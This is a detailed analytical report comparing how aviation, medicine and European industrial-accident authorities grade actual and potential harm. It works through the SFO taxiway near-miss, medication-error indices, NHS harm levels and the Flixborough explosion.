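Nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged when an aircraft flew over a taxiway at San Francisco International Airport (SFO). But in Flight Safety Foundation's *Crew Lack of Awareness Cited in SFO Taxiway Overflight Incident*, the NTSB's chairman says the event "could very easily have had a catastrophic outcome".

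The event was not an accident under US law, because the definition in eCFR's *§ 830.2 Definitions* requires death, serious injury or substantial damage. The NTSB published its findings as an "incident report". French investigators list it as a serious incident in BEA's *Serious Incident to the Airbus A320 registered C-FKCK*. That label fits ICAO's guidance better, because ICAO lists attempted landings on a taxiway as an example of a serious incident.

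The classification in the US reporting rules mattered more. FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 49. Transportation § 49.830.5 Immediate notification* requires an airline to notify the NTSB immediately if an airliner lands on a taxiway or takes off from one. The Federal Register (2010) records the proposal to add those events, which need not harm anyone, so regulators clearly wanted to hear about some near misses. But the Air Canada airliner pulled up at 60 feet without landing, and federal officials said the airline did not have to report the event immediately, according to ABC7 News' *Sources say evidence deleted in Air Canada near-miss at SFO*.

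By the time Air Canada recognised how serious the event was, the cockpit voice recorder had recorded over the approach. The narrow reporting rule probably contributed to this loss of the investigators' best evidence of what the pilots said and noticed. Despite the event's low classification, the NTSB investigated it thoroughly and made seven safety recommendations, including one for a system to warn pilots who are not lined up with a runway.

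### The European Risk Classification Scheme

The European Union has a second rating that disregards the outcome. Regulation 376/2014, its law on reporting aviation occurrences, called for a common way to classify their risk, and the resulting European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS) has applied since January 2021. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) requires the scheme to address the risk of an occurrence "and not its actual outcome".

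A rating takes five steps:

1. Choose the type of accident that the event would most likely have become. There are ten types, such as a collision in the air, a collision on a runway and damage on the ground.
2. Estimate the possible deaths: none, 1, 2 to 19, 20 to 100, or more than 100. An aircraft with room for more than 100 passengers goes straight into the highest band.
3. Combine the two into a severity letter. The letters run from E (no deaths) through I, M and S to X (more than 100 deaths), but some types of accident cannot reach X.
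4. Identify the barrier that stopped the event from becoming that accident. Add its weight to the weights of any later barriers that were still in place. Earlier barriers do not count, and neither do any that failed.
5. Convert the total to a score from 0 to 9. A total of 1 or 2 gives a score of 1, a total of 3 or 4 gives 2, and so on. A score of 0 means that no barriers were left and the worst likely outcome happened.

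The rating consists of the letter and the score. The scheme did not exist in 2017, but the San Francisco case shows how it works. The last column gives one reasonable reading of the NTSB's findings.

| Barrier | Weight | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 | The taxiway lights made it look like a runway |
| 2. Planning before the flight | 2 | The pilots gave little weight to the notice that 28L would close |
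| 3. Regulations and procedures | 3 | They did not tune in the runway's guidance signal, as the airline required |
| 4. Situational awareness and action | 2 | They mistook the taxiway for the runway |
| 5. Warning systems | 3 | No automatic system alerted them |
| 6. Late recovery | 1 | They abandoned the landing: this barrier stopped the accident |
| 7. Protections, including luck, once an event has occurred | 1 | Little would have softened a collision |
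| 8. Low energy | 1 | Does not apply to a high-speed collision |

Only the sixth barrier counts, so the total and the score are both 1. Giving some credit for the seventh barrier would raise the total to 2 but leave the score at 1. The A320 could carry more than 100 passengers, so the rating is X1.

The Commission also gives every rating a number, so that analysts can add up the risk of many events. X0 is worth 1,000,000, and each extra point of barrier score divides the value by ten, so X1 is worth 100,000. The numbers also determine the colours that show how urgently authorities should act. Ratings of 10 or less are green, those from 50 to 1,000 are yellow, and those of 5,000 or more are red, a threshold that the San Francisco rating is well above.

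With no barriers left, the values for X, S, M, I and E are in the ratio 100 : 50 : 10 : 1 : 0.1, which roughly tracks the number of deaths in each band. Each point of barrier score divides the value by ten, so the result resembles a calculation of expected deaths in which each point makes the outcome ten times less likely. On that reading, X1 means about a one-in-ten chance of the full disaster. The regulation gives no evidence for the factor of ten, so it is best treated as a convention.

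X1 has the same value as M0, an accident in which 2 to 19 people could die and no barrier was left. A near-landing that hurt nobody therefore counts as much as the crash of a small passenger aircraft, and ten times as much as an accident that could kill one person (I0).

At the top of its scale, though, the scheme has the same limitation as INES. A collision on that taxiway might have killed several times as many people as the crash of a single A320, but both would be rated X.

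### Why outcomes are not enough

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has defended this approach with an example, which the Flight Safety Foundation quotes. A near miss between two aircraft in flight counts as a serious incident, although it carries far more risk than a ground vehicle badly damaging a parked aircraft, which counts as an accident.

The same article reports EASA figures for 2017, in which 103 airline accidents and serious incidents had a higher risk by ERCS score and 11 had a lower one. Most events in the formal classes were therefore risky. The figures do not include risky events that investigators had classed as ordinary incidents, which are the ones a rule based on outcomes would be most likely to miss.

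The general case for rating potential harm has three premises:

1. The purpose of the rating is to prevent future harm.
2. Similar failures can end in disaster or in nothing, and chance often decides which.
3. The harmless endings are much more common.

If all three hold, anyone who looks only at outcomes will ignore most of the evidence about what causes disasters.

ICAO accepts the first premise for aviation, where prevention is the "sole objective" of an investigation. The premise does not hold for every use of a severity scale. Insurers paying claims and historians counting deaths need to know the actual harm, and have little use for a measure of potential harm.

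The San Francisco incident is good evidence for the second premise. Both pilots said afterwards that they never saw the aircraft on the taxiway. They pulled up because, in the captain's words, "things were not adding up". That took some skill, because a crew more confident in what it saw might have continued. But they were also lucky that their doubts arose when they did, since they were already over the first aircraft.

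Arithmetic supports the third premise. If one in ten approaches like this one ended in a collision, an airport could have five of them and still have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of no collisions. Managers who watched only for accidents would probably conclude that nothing was wrong.

However, the conclusion depends on near misses having the same causes as disasters, and some have different causes. Pilots or alarms may catch one kind of mistake almost every time, so it produces hundreds of near misses and no deaths. If investigators only counted near misses, they would spend their time on the failures that existing defences handle best. They also need to know how close each event came to an accident, which is why both ICAO and the ERCS look at the defences that remained.

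US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where disasters are rare, all count near misses or early warning signs as reportable incidents, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025). The San Francisco case shows that rules can include some near misses and still leave out the worst ones.

### Subjectivity, hindsight and worst cases

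Nobody observes what would have happened, so critics can reasonably object that a rating of potential harm depends on the rater's imagination. This objection applies to the ERCS despite its detailed rules, because none of its ten accident types quite fits the San Francisco incident. A "collision on runway" has to occur on a runway or another designated landing area, and a taxiway is neither. "Obstacle collision in flight" covers things that rise from the ground, but its examples are buildings, trees and cables, not aircraft. "Ground damage" covers areas other than runways, but it is meant for aircraft operating on the ground, and its highest letter is M.

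Raters could also disagree about which barrier stopped the accident. The pilots' sense that something was wrong might count as situational awareness, the fourth barrier. Late recovery would then still have been available, and the total would be 3 instead of 1. The table shows the four combinations, assuming that nothing would have reduced the harm from the collision.

| Likely type of accident | Stopped by late recovery | Stopped by situational awareness |
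|---|---|---|
| Collision on runway, or with an obstacle | X1, red, 100,000 | X2, red, 10,000 |
| Ground damage | M1, red, 10,000 | M2, yellow, 1,000 |

The numbers differ by a factor of 100, which is a serious problem because EASA adds them up to rank types of accident by total risk. One X1 event counts for as much as a hundred X3 events, so a few disputed ratings could change the ranking. The colours are more reliable, since three of the four combinations are red and the fourth depends on classifying an airliner landing on top of other airliners as "ground damage".

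Ratings of actual harm also involve judgement. Estimates of the death toll from Haiti's 2010 earthquake differed by a factor of seven, and ICAO takes a page to explain which kinds of aircraft damage make an event an accident. Still, better evidence can settle how many people died. Evidence can also show which defences were in place at San Francisco, but it cannot establish what would have happened if the pilots had waited a few more seconds.

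Hindsight also distorts ratings, because people who know how an event ended tend to think that ending was likely all along. A rater who knows that everyone landed safely may overestimate the defences. After investigating a crash, the same rater may overestimate how close the next near miss came to disaster. Overestimating the defences is the more dangerous error in a reporting system, because the people who decide whether to report an event already know that it ended without harm.

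The ERCS requires raters to go through a fixed list of barriers, which gives them some protection against hindsight. But when they lack information, it also lets them mark a barrier as "remaining assumed" or "failed assumed", and hindsight can influence those assumptions. They would matter in the San Francisco case because, without the voice recording, the only account of what the pilots noticed came from their memories, which were incomplete and changed over time. The first officer could not recall whether they had discussed the closure of runway 28L before the flight. Several weeks after the event, the captain said that they had, but that they had expected to land before it closed.

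A stricter remedy would be to give raters a description of the event that stops just before the outcome. Another is to decide in advance which events count. Ortega proposes that AI companies write down their safety argument before releasing a system and then report any event that weakens a claim in it. Applying this rule means judging whether a claim still holds, which is easier than imagining an accident that never happened.

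The objection that everything is potentially catastrophic is correct if only severity is considered. Under the ERCS, almost any event on an airliner with more than 100 seats can get an X if the rater has a crash in mind, so the letter barely separates a faulty sensor from a near-collision. The barrier score distinguishes them. If engineers find a fault while every later barrier is still in place, the barrier total is 17 and the rating is X9, which has a value of 0.001, a hundred-millionth of the value of X1.

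A drawback of this answer is that the rating measures risk and not severity alone, as the asteroid scales do. It also works only where experts can list the defences in advance and roughly agree on their strength, which aviation has had decades to do. In a field without such a list, a rater could call almost any failure one step from disaster, and it would be hard to prove otherwise.

### A separate class, a separate axis or a cap

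Scale designers have found several ways to count potential harm without confusing it with actual harm. ICAO uses a separate class, the "serious incident", which gets nearly the same treatment as an accident but doesn't imply that anyone died. This works well for deciding whether to investigate, since that decision only needs a yes or a no.

The ICAO classification works less well for ranking events by severity. Its examples of serious incidents range from attempted landings on taxiways to pilots needing emergency oxygen, and the class does not distinguish between them. People also tend to read the classes as a ranking with accidents at the top, which puts the San Francisco incident below an event in which jet blast knocks someone over and breaks their arm.

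The ERCS puts potential harm on a separate axis, as do the matrices that some hospitals use for medical errors. This gives the most information about near misses and allows the San Francisco event to rank above the broken arm. But an ERCS rating describes what happened poorly. If an airliner hit the ground and everyone on board survived through luck, the seventh barrier would have stopped the worst outcome. The event could therefore also be rated X1, the same as one in which no aircraft touched another. European authorities can avoid that confusion because they still have ICAO's classes and the casualty figures.

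INES combines actual and potential harm into one number but caps the rating for potential harm at Level 3, below the level given to any event that causes a death from radiation. The cap reserves the higher levels for events with real consequences, so the public can trust that a Level 5 event was not just a near miss. It also limits how much a rater can inflate the rating by overestimating what could have happened.

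A cap ranks the worst near misses too low. If aviation used a similar cap, the San Francisco near miss would rank below every fatal accident, including the crash of a light aircraft with only its pilot on board. That ranking is defensible in a headline, because the crash killed someone and the near miss did not. It would be a mistake in a safety budget, where the aim is to prevent the next collision, because a regulator who followed it would have less reason to pay for a system that warns pilots when they are about to land on a taxiway.

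The choice therefore depends on who will use the rating. A cap suits a single number meant for the public, and a separate class suits a rule about which events to investigate. Potential harm should be rated on its own axis, published next to the actual outcome, when the rating is used to decide which dangers to tackle first.

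## Severity, seriousness and error: grading harm in medicine

Aviation authorities ask how bad an occurrence was and how bad it could have been. Doctors, drug companies and hospitals ask more questions and use a separate scale for each. When a patient reacts badly to a drug, they may grade how intense the reaction was, decide whether its outcome means the company must alert a regulator, classify any mistake that led to it, and decide whether the hospital must investigate. The same event can rank high on one scale and low on another.

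### Severe and serious

Drug regulators give "severe" and "serious" different meanings. The guideline ICH E2A, which an international conference drew up for regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States, appears in the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995). It uses "severe" for the intensity of an event and "serious" for its outcome. An adverse event, meaning any unwanted medical occurrence in a patient who has received a drug, is serious if it meets any one of these criteria:

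- It results in death.
- It is life-threatening.
- It requires a hospital stay or prolongs one.
- It results in persistent or significant disability or incapacity.
- It is a birth defect.

A headache that keeps someone in bed for a day is severe but not serious, while a mild heart attack is serious if the patient has to stay in hospital.

"Life-threatening" means that the patient was at risk of death at the time. An event that might have killed the patient if it had been worse does not count, so the definition is stricter than aviation's "serious incident". Some potential harm still counts as serious, because doctors should usually also include events that needed intervention to prevent one of the listed outcomes. One of the FDA's examples is intensive emergency treatment for an allergic tightening of the airways, even if the patient then goes home.

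To require an urgent report, a serious event must also be unexpected, meaning that its nature or severity doesn't match the existing product information, and somebody must reasonably suspect that the drug caused it. A company running a trial then has 7 calendar days to notify regulators if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening, and 15 days otherwise. A known fatal reaction ordinarily needs no urgent report, although a rise in its frequency may need one.

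Severity also affects whether a reaction is expected. If the product information lists hepatitis, the first case of fulminant hepatitis, a sudden and much more dangerous form, counts as unexpected.

### Grades 1 to 5

A yes-or-no test is enough to decide which reports regulators must see at once, but researchers comparing two cancer drugs need to know how bad each side effect was. They use the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE), which date back to 1982 according to the National Cancer Institute's *CTCAE and Adverse Event Reporting*. The current edition is the institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025). The table gives shortened versions of the general definitions and the criteria for two adverse events.

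| Grade | General meaning | Diarrhoea | Headache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild; no treatment needed | Change in consistency or frequency | Mild pain |
| 2 | Moderate; minimal treatment needed, or limits on tasks such as shopping and cooking | 4–6 more stools a day than usual, or limits on such tasks | Moderate pain, or limits on such tasks |
| 3 | Severe but not immediately life-threatening; hospital care needed, or limits on self-care such as washing and dressing | At least 7 more stools a day than usual, hospital care or intravenous treatment needed, or limits on self-care | Severe pain, or limits on self-care |
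| 4 | Life-threatening; urgent treatment needed | Life-threatening; urgent treatment needed | No such grade |
| 5 | Death | Death | No such grade |

Meeting any one of a grade's conditions is enough to assign it. Many conditions depend on the treatment that was "indicated" (medically called for), whether or not the patient received it. A shortage of hospital beds therefore doesn't lower anyone's grade, but doctors have to agree on what a patient needed.

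CTCAE grades combine intensity with outcome, since needing hospital care can make an event both Grade 3 and serious. But grade and seriousness can differ. If a headache leaves a patient unable to wash or dress but they stay at home, the event is Grade 3 but not serious. A heart attack without symptoms, found only on a scan or heart trace, is Grade 2, but it counts as serious if doctors admit the patient.

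Grades are more reliable for comparing two cases of diarrhoea than for comparing diarrhoea with something else. Fainting is always Grade 3, even if the patient recovers within a minute, which gives it the same grade as diarrhoea that requires a hospital stay.

The new edition also changes how doctors grade patients whose laboratory results were abnormal before treatment, according to the institute's *NCI Releases Updated Version of the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events*. With a fixed threshold, a patient who was already anaemic could look as if the drug had harmed them. OncoDaily's *CTCAE v6.0 vs. v5.0* reports that trials in two of the institute's own programmes did not switch at once, so researchers comparing trials need to check which edition each one used.

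### One wrong dose in nine categories

CTCAE grades do not show whether anyone made a mistake. The US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP) has an index, which it dates to 1996, that classifies medication errors by whether they reached the patient and how they affected the patient.

Suppose a doctor means to prescribe 1 milligram of a strong painkiller but writes 10. The table below gives shortened definitions from the NCC MERP (2022) index and, in the last column, an invented example for each category.

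| Category | Definition | The tenfold dose |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | The prescribing software offers 1 and 10 milligrams side by side, but nobody has yet chosen the wrong one |
| B | Error did not reach the patient | A pharmacist notices and corrects the dose |
| C | Reached the patient without causing harm | The patient takes the dose and is fine |
| D | Needed monitoring to confirm no harm, or intervention to prevent it | Nurses watch the patient's breathing overnight, and it stays normal |
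| E | Temporary harm that needed intervention | The patient vomits repeatedly and needs treatment |
| F | Temporary harm that needed a hospital stay or a longer one | The patient becomes confused and stays two extra days |
| G | Permanent harm | The drowsy patient falls and is left with a permanent limp |
| H | Needed intervention to sustain life | The patient stops breathing, and staff revive them |
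| I | Death | The patient dies |

The doctor makes the same mistake in every row from B to I, but the category depends on the pharmacist, the patient's tolerance for the drug, and how quickly the staff react. The categories help a hospital measure how much harm its errors cause. They are much less useful for deciding whether to replace the prescribing software, for the same reasons that aviation authorities rate near misses by what could have happened.

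The order of the upper categories is also debatable. A patient who stops breathing and recovers completely is in Category H, which ranks above Category G, where a patient left with a permanent limp would be, although most patients would surely prefer the first outcome.

A circular diagram of the index from 2001 used misleading colours, showing Category A, the least severe category, in red and death in green. NCC MERP did not correct this until 2022, when it made Category A yellow and death red.

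Some researchers use the index to rate potential harm. In *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, three senior specialists in newborn care rated errors in prescriptions for intravenous feeding as if every error had reached the patient, which ruled out Categories A and B. They saw each patient's age, weight and laboratory results but did not know the outcome, so hindsight could not influence them. An error was assigned a category if at least two of the three chose it. If all three differed, the researchers left the error out of the main analysis and discussed it individually. This was a reasonable way to handle disagreement, but it removed the most ambiguous errors from the totals.

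### Letting the worst case decide

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, uses a Safety Assessment Code to decide which events need a root cause analysis, in which a team investigates why something went wrong. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015) reproduces a modified version of the code with worked examples.

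Staff first choose a severity. "Catastrophic" means death or a major permanent loss of function, "major" includes lesser permanent losses, "moderate" means a longer stay or more care for one or two patients, and "minor" means none of these. They then estimate a probability, from "frequent" (several times a year) to "remote" (once in 5 to 30 years), and read off the code. A code of 3 requires an investigation.

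| Severity | Code if frequent | Code if occasional, uncommon or remote |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 3 | 3 |
| Major | 3 | 2 |
| Moderate | 2 | 1 |
| Minor | 1 | 1 |

Staff assess both the actual and the potential severity and use whichever is worse. In one example, a patient slides off a shower chair and hits his face, hip and shoulder. X-rays show no fractures, and the actual severity is minor. Similar falls have killed people, so the potential severity is catastrophic and the code is 3. The tenfold dose would presumably get a 3 in every row from B to I, because it could have killed the patient each time. The VA's code therefore doesn't capture the differences that the NCC MERP index records.

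Probability changes the code only when a major or moderate event is frequent. The three lower probabilities all give the same code for a given severity. A catastrophic event always gets a 3, and a minor one always gets a 1. The National Patient Safety Foundation explains that probability's small role is deliberate, because probability is usually the most subjective part of the rating.

The design also hides an inconsistency in which probability the rater estimates. For the fall, it is how often such a patient would suffer a catastrophic injury. In another example, where a magnetic resonance scanner pulls in a patient's oxygen cylinder, it is how often metal objects get into the room. The choice makes no difference because both events are potentially catastrophic.

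Raters use most of their judgement in choosing a "reasonable" worst case, and likelihood affects that choice. When a cleaner reports poisonous plants in a children's waiting room, the raters call the potential severity only moderate, because fatal poisonings are extremely rare. The plants get a code of 1, but the hospital still removes them.

Other health organisations consider potential harm only when rating near misses. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Safety assessment code matrix*, from a Massachusetts state agency, rates an actual adverse event by the patient's true condition and a near miss by the worst case. The Health Quality and Safety Commission's *Consequence Table* (2012), from New Zealand, also rates the two differently, but uses the most likely potential outcome for a near miss. Under either approach, a tenfold dose that a pharmacist intercepts could rate higher than one that reaches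 the patient and causes vomiting. The VA avoids this by using the actual or potential severity, whichever is worse.

The disadvantage of the VA's approach is that it could require many investigations. By contrast, NHS England, which leads the public health service in England, tells staff in its *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* to grade the actual impact on the patient and not to speculate about potential harm. According to NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026), staff graded 739,846 incidents between January and March 2026, and about 697,000 of them caused no physical harm or low harm. If one in a hundred of those 697,000 could plausibly have killed someone, the VA's rule would require about 7,000 extra investigations in three months, nearly as many as the 7,737 incidents recorded as severe or fatal.

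Limiting investigations to code 3 also makes events with lower codes harder to study. *RCAs in the rehab department* (2022), which studied adverse events through the VA's investigation reports, warns that it probably missed such events.

### How far raters agree

Researchers often measure agreement between raters with kappa (κ), which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

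A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Correcting for chance matters in medicine because most incidents are minor. Suppose two raters each put 94% of incidents under "no or low harm" and the rest under "moderate or worse", roughly the split in England. They would agree on 88.7% of incidents by chance alone, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only about 0.11. Under the convention in *Towards standardized measurement of adverse events in spine surgery*, that is "slight" agreement, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", and higher ones are "almost perfect".

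Raters can agree very well after training. For *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, three pharmacists classified the same sets of children's records and discussed their differences. Their kappa for the potential severity of prescribing errors was at least 0.76 before they began to work independently, and 1.0 a year later. These figures are close to a best case, because the pharmacists belonged to one research team and treated the most experienced member's answers as the standard.

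Doctors and nurses using written criteria at separate hospitals agreed less often. *Prospective assessment of inter-rater reliability of a neonatal adverse event severity scale* tested a scale for newborns that, like CTCAE, has specific criteria for some events and general ones for the rest. Pairs of observers in the United States, Canada, Japan and Belgium graded 240 events. They chose the same grade for 67 of 120 events (56%) without the scale and 76 of the other 120 (63%) with it.

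The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the events rather than between the raters. Unlike simple agreement, it gives more weight to a three-grade disagreement than to a one-grade disagreement. The correlation rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.69, which was only just statistically significant. Written criteria evidently helped, but observers still disagreed on more than a third of the events.

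A more basic problem with the NCC MERP index is that some of its categories are hard to tell apart. For *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), researchers invited 550 users of a US error database to classify 27 scenarios using the index alone, a paper flowchart or a computerised flowchart. They regrouped the nine categories before analysing the answers because people could interpret some of them as substantially similar, so the agreement they measured cannot show whether people can apply all nine.

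Guidance from NHS England shows that one mistake staff make is to confuse a precaution with a harm. They ask whether every fall counts as "low harm" because nurses carry out extra observations afterwards. It does not, because checking a patient for injury does not mean the patient was injured. The question is understandable, since the definition of low harm mentions extra observation. The NCC MERP index makes a similar distinction between categories C and D, based on whether the patient needed monitoring.

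Another confusion is between the severity of a condition and its effect on the patient. Doctors grade pressure ulcers by category, but the categories do not correspond to levels of harm. A category 3 ulcer that needs three months of extra care is moderate harm, but the same ulcer on a heel is severe harm if it is likely to affect the patient's mobility after it heals. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* describes clearer definitions of the borders between low, moderate and severe harm, but says that some subjectivity will remain.

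Raters must also judge whether the incident caused the harm. In early 2026, staff in England recorded 4,126 fatal incidents and 3,611 severe ones, although one might expect severe injuries to outnumber deaths. This may be partly because staff choose "fatal" whenever a patient has died and the incident may have contributed.

Clinicians and patients also differ, especially about feelings. Patients can report their own symptoms with a questionnaire, the National Cancer Institute's *Patient-Reported Outcomes version of the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (PRO-CTCAE®)*. *The Japanese version of the National Cancer Institute’s patient-reported outcomes version* compared patients' answers with clinicians' CTCAE grades. Among patients whose clinicians had recorded no vomiting, 87.5% also reported none. For anxiety, the figure was only 34.3%. Some of that anxiety may have been too mild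 or brief to count as an adverse event, but clinicians probably missed some that did count.

### Psychological harm

Medical scales treat psychological harm in different ways. NCC MERP includes emotional and psychological impairment in its definition of harm, so a single category covers both physical and psychological harm. CTCAE lists anxiety as an adverse event with its own grade. NHS England used to combine physical and psychological harm in one rating but separated them after feedback from staff, patients and families. Staff now grade every patient involved in an incident on both scales. The table gives shortened versions of these two scales.

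| Level | Physical harm | Psychological harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | No physical harm | No specific harm beyond the unpleasantness of being involved |
| Low | Extra observation or minor treatment, at most one further visit, and no loss of independence | Distress that needs at most one visit, disrupts normal activities for a few days at most, or leads to no new diagnosis or significant deterioration |
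| Moderate | Further treatment for under six months, under two weeks' extra hospital care, or limited independence for under six months | Distress that needs treatment for under six months, disrupts normal activities for more than a few days, or leads to a new diagnosis or significant deterioration with recovery expected within six months |
| Severe | Permanent harm, immediate life-saving treatment, a shorter life expectancy, or limited independence for six months or more | Distress that needs treatment for over six months, disrupts normal activities or independent living for over six months, or leads to a new diagnosis or significant deterioration without recovery expected within six months |
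| Fatal | The patient died, and the incident may have contributed | No such level |

The physical scale avoids the awkward order of the NCC MERP index. It grades the harm to the patient who stopped breathing and recovered as severe, the same as the harm to the patient with the permanent limp, so staff don't have to rank one above the other.

The definition of low psychological harm is poorly worded because it requires only one of the listed conditions, whereas low physical harm must meet all of its conditions. A patient who is too distressed to work for eight months but never receives a diagnosis therefore meets one condition for severe harm and one for low harm. Staff presumably choose the higher level, but the definition would be clearer if it required all the conditions.

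Physical and psychological harm have separate scales, but at least moderate harm on either one triggers the Duty of Candour, a legal duty to be open with patients when their care has gone wrong. The duty therefore applies when a patient suffers severe psychological harm, even if the physical harm is low. The same scales apply to patients in incidents involving software, including AI tools.

Staff can grade psychological harm without mental health training, and they can revise the grade later. NHS England left psychological harm out of its figures for early 2026 because it had low confidence in the grades while staff were still getting used to assigning them.

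Asking patients would probably help, given how often the Japanese patients reported anxiety that clinicians had not recorded. NHS England calls it good practice to discuss the level of harm with the patient where practical. In New Zealand, the Health Quality and Safety Commission's *Hospital and specialist services Severity Assessment Code (SAC) examples 2023* (2023) requires staff to take the views and experiences of patients and their families into account in both the provisional and the final rating.

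## Combining kinds of harm into one level: the European industrial accident scale

NHS England's staff grade physical and psychological harm separately, so they never have to decide how much distress is as bad as a broken hip. Authorities that grade chemical accidents do have to compare different kinds of harm. An explosion can kill workers, injure neighbours, pollute a river and ruin a company, and the European scale of industrial accidents combines all of these harms into one level from 1 to 6.

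The scale belongs to the European Union's Seveso Directive, a law on sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. The directive is named after an Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. The national authorities that apply the directive made the scale official in February 1994, according to ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents.

Inspectors rate an accident on 18 parameters, each with six levels. Under the maximum rule, the highest rating becomes the accident's level. The table gives ten of the thresholds from IMPEL's *Lessons learnt from industrial accidents* (2019), a seminar report from a network of European environmental authorities. Amounts of money are in 1993 prices.

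| Parameter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance released, relative to the directive's threshold | Under 0.1% | 0.1–1% | 1–10% | 10–100% | 1–10 times | 10 times or more |
| Explosive involved (tonnes of TNT) | Under 0.1 | 0.1–1 | 1–5 | 5–50 | 50–500 | 500 or more |
| Deaths among employees | – | 1 | 2–5 | 6–19 | 20–49 | 50 or more |
| Deaths among outside rescuers | – | – | 1 | 2–5 | 6–19 | 20 or more |
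| Deaths among the public | – | – | – | 1 | 2–5 | 6 or more |
| Members of the public in hospital for at least 24 hours | – | – | 1–5 | 6–19 | 20–49 | 50 or more |
| Evacuation or confinement (people × hours) | – | Under 500 | 500–5,000 | 5,000–50,000 | 50,000–500,000 | 500,000 or more |
| Riverbank or waterway to clean (km) | 0.1–0.5 | 0.5–2 | 2–10 | 10–50 | 50–200 | 200 or more |
| Property damage on the site (€ million) | 0.1–0.5 | 0.5–2 | 2–10 | 10–50 | 50–200 | 200 or more |
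| Property damage and lost production off the site (€ million) | – | 0.05–0.1 | 0.1–0.5 | 0.5–2 | 2–10 | 10 or more |

The first two rows rate the event itself, so a huge release can reach level 6 even if the wind carries it harmlessly out to sea. The other 16 parameters rate effects. The table omits some of these, including minor injuries, homelessness, power cuts, dead wildlife, polluted soil and clean-up costs.

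### Flixborough

On 1 June 1974 a temporary pipe failed at a plant near Flixborough, in eastern England, that made an ingredient of nylon. About 50 tonnes of hot cyclohexane, a liquid similar to petrol, escaped and exploded. The explosion killed 28 people, all workers on the site.

Most of the facts in the next table come from a French government note, DREAL Centre-Val de Loire's *Echelle européenne et indice pour compléter la "communication"*. The size of the explosion comes from the official inquiry, the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975).

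| Parameter | Known facts | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Substance released | About 50 tonnes; the note omits the directive's threshold for cyclohexane | 4 if the threshold is above 50 tonnes and no higher than 500 |
| Explosive involved | Equivalent to 15–45 tons of TNT | 4 |
| Deaths | 28 employees | 5 |
| Hospital stays of at least 24 hours | 36 injured on the site and 53 outside; length of stay unknown | 6 if at least 50 of the 53 stayed that long |
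| Minor injuries | Hundreds outside the site; number treated unknown | 6 if at least 200 members of the public received treatment |
| People homeless or unable to work | 1,821 homes and 167 shops and factories damaged; number of people unknown | 6 if at least 500 |
| Evacuation | 3,000 people; duration unknown | 4 after 2 hours, 5 after 17 hours, 6 after a week |
| Environmental harm | No figures | Unknown |
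| Property damage | $378 million in total; price year and off-site share unknown | 5 or 6 |

The official French rating of the Flixborough accident, on ARIA, is 4 for dangerous substances, 6 for human and social consequences, 1 for the environment and 5 for economic consequences. It is therefore a level 6 accident.

The 6 probably comes from the 53 people injured outside the plant, since 28 employee deaths reach only level 5. It is uncertain whether all 53 count as seriously injured. The French note calls their injuries serious, but the inquiry describes them only as casualties recorded by a police bureau. *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, describes them only as "reported injuries". If four of them went home the same day, this parameter would fall to level 5. The overall level would then depend on even less certain facts, such as how many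 people needed treatment for cuts from broken glass.

If the 53 do qualify, no other parameter affects the level. Flixborough would still be at level 6 if all 28 workers had survived. It would also be at level 6 if the plant had exploded on an ordinary working day instead of a Saturday, although the inquiry concluded that casualties would have been much higher.

The economic rating is uncertain too. Marsh (2023), in *Temporary Reactor Bypass Line Rupture*, puts the loss at $359 million in 2021 dollars. That is roughly $190 million in 1993 prices, below the €200 million needed for level 6. But if the French figure of $378 million is in 1993 dollars, the damage was well above that threshold. Off-site damage would also have reached level 6 if it averaged about €5,000 per damaged building.

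### Implied exchange rates

Harms at the same level of the scale count as equally bad. Any of these is level 4: one death among the public, 6 to 19 deaths among employees, €10 million to €50 million of damage on the site, or 10 to 50 km of riverbank that needs cleaning.

The scale therefore implies a price for a death. The table shows this price at each level, calculated by dividing the lowest amount of damage by the lowest number of deaths.

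| Level | On-site damage equal to one employee's death | On-site damage equal to one death among the public | Off-site damage equal to one death among the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | €0.5 million | – | – |
| 3 | €1 million | – | – |
| 4 | €1.7 million | €10 million | €0.5 million |
| 5 | €2.5 million | €25 million | €1 million |
| 6 | €4 million | €33 million | €1.7 million |

These values are inconsistent across levels. An employee's death is equivalent to eight times as much damage at level 6 as at level 2, because the threshold for damage rises 400-fold between those levels and the threshold for deaths only 50-fold. A death among the public counts as much as 6 employee deaths at level 4, 10 at level 5 and about 8 at level 6.

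From level 3 upwards, a euro of damage outside the site also counts 20 to 25 times as much as a euro of damage inside it. Some preference for outsiders is reasonable, since they did not choose the risk and the company profits from it. But the scale oddly puts half a million euros of damage to neighbouring buildings at level 4, the same as the death of somebody living in one of them, and above the deaths of five employees, which are level 3.

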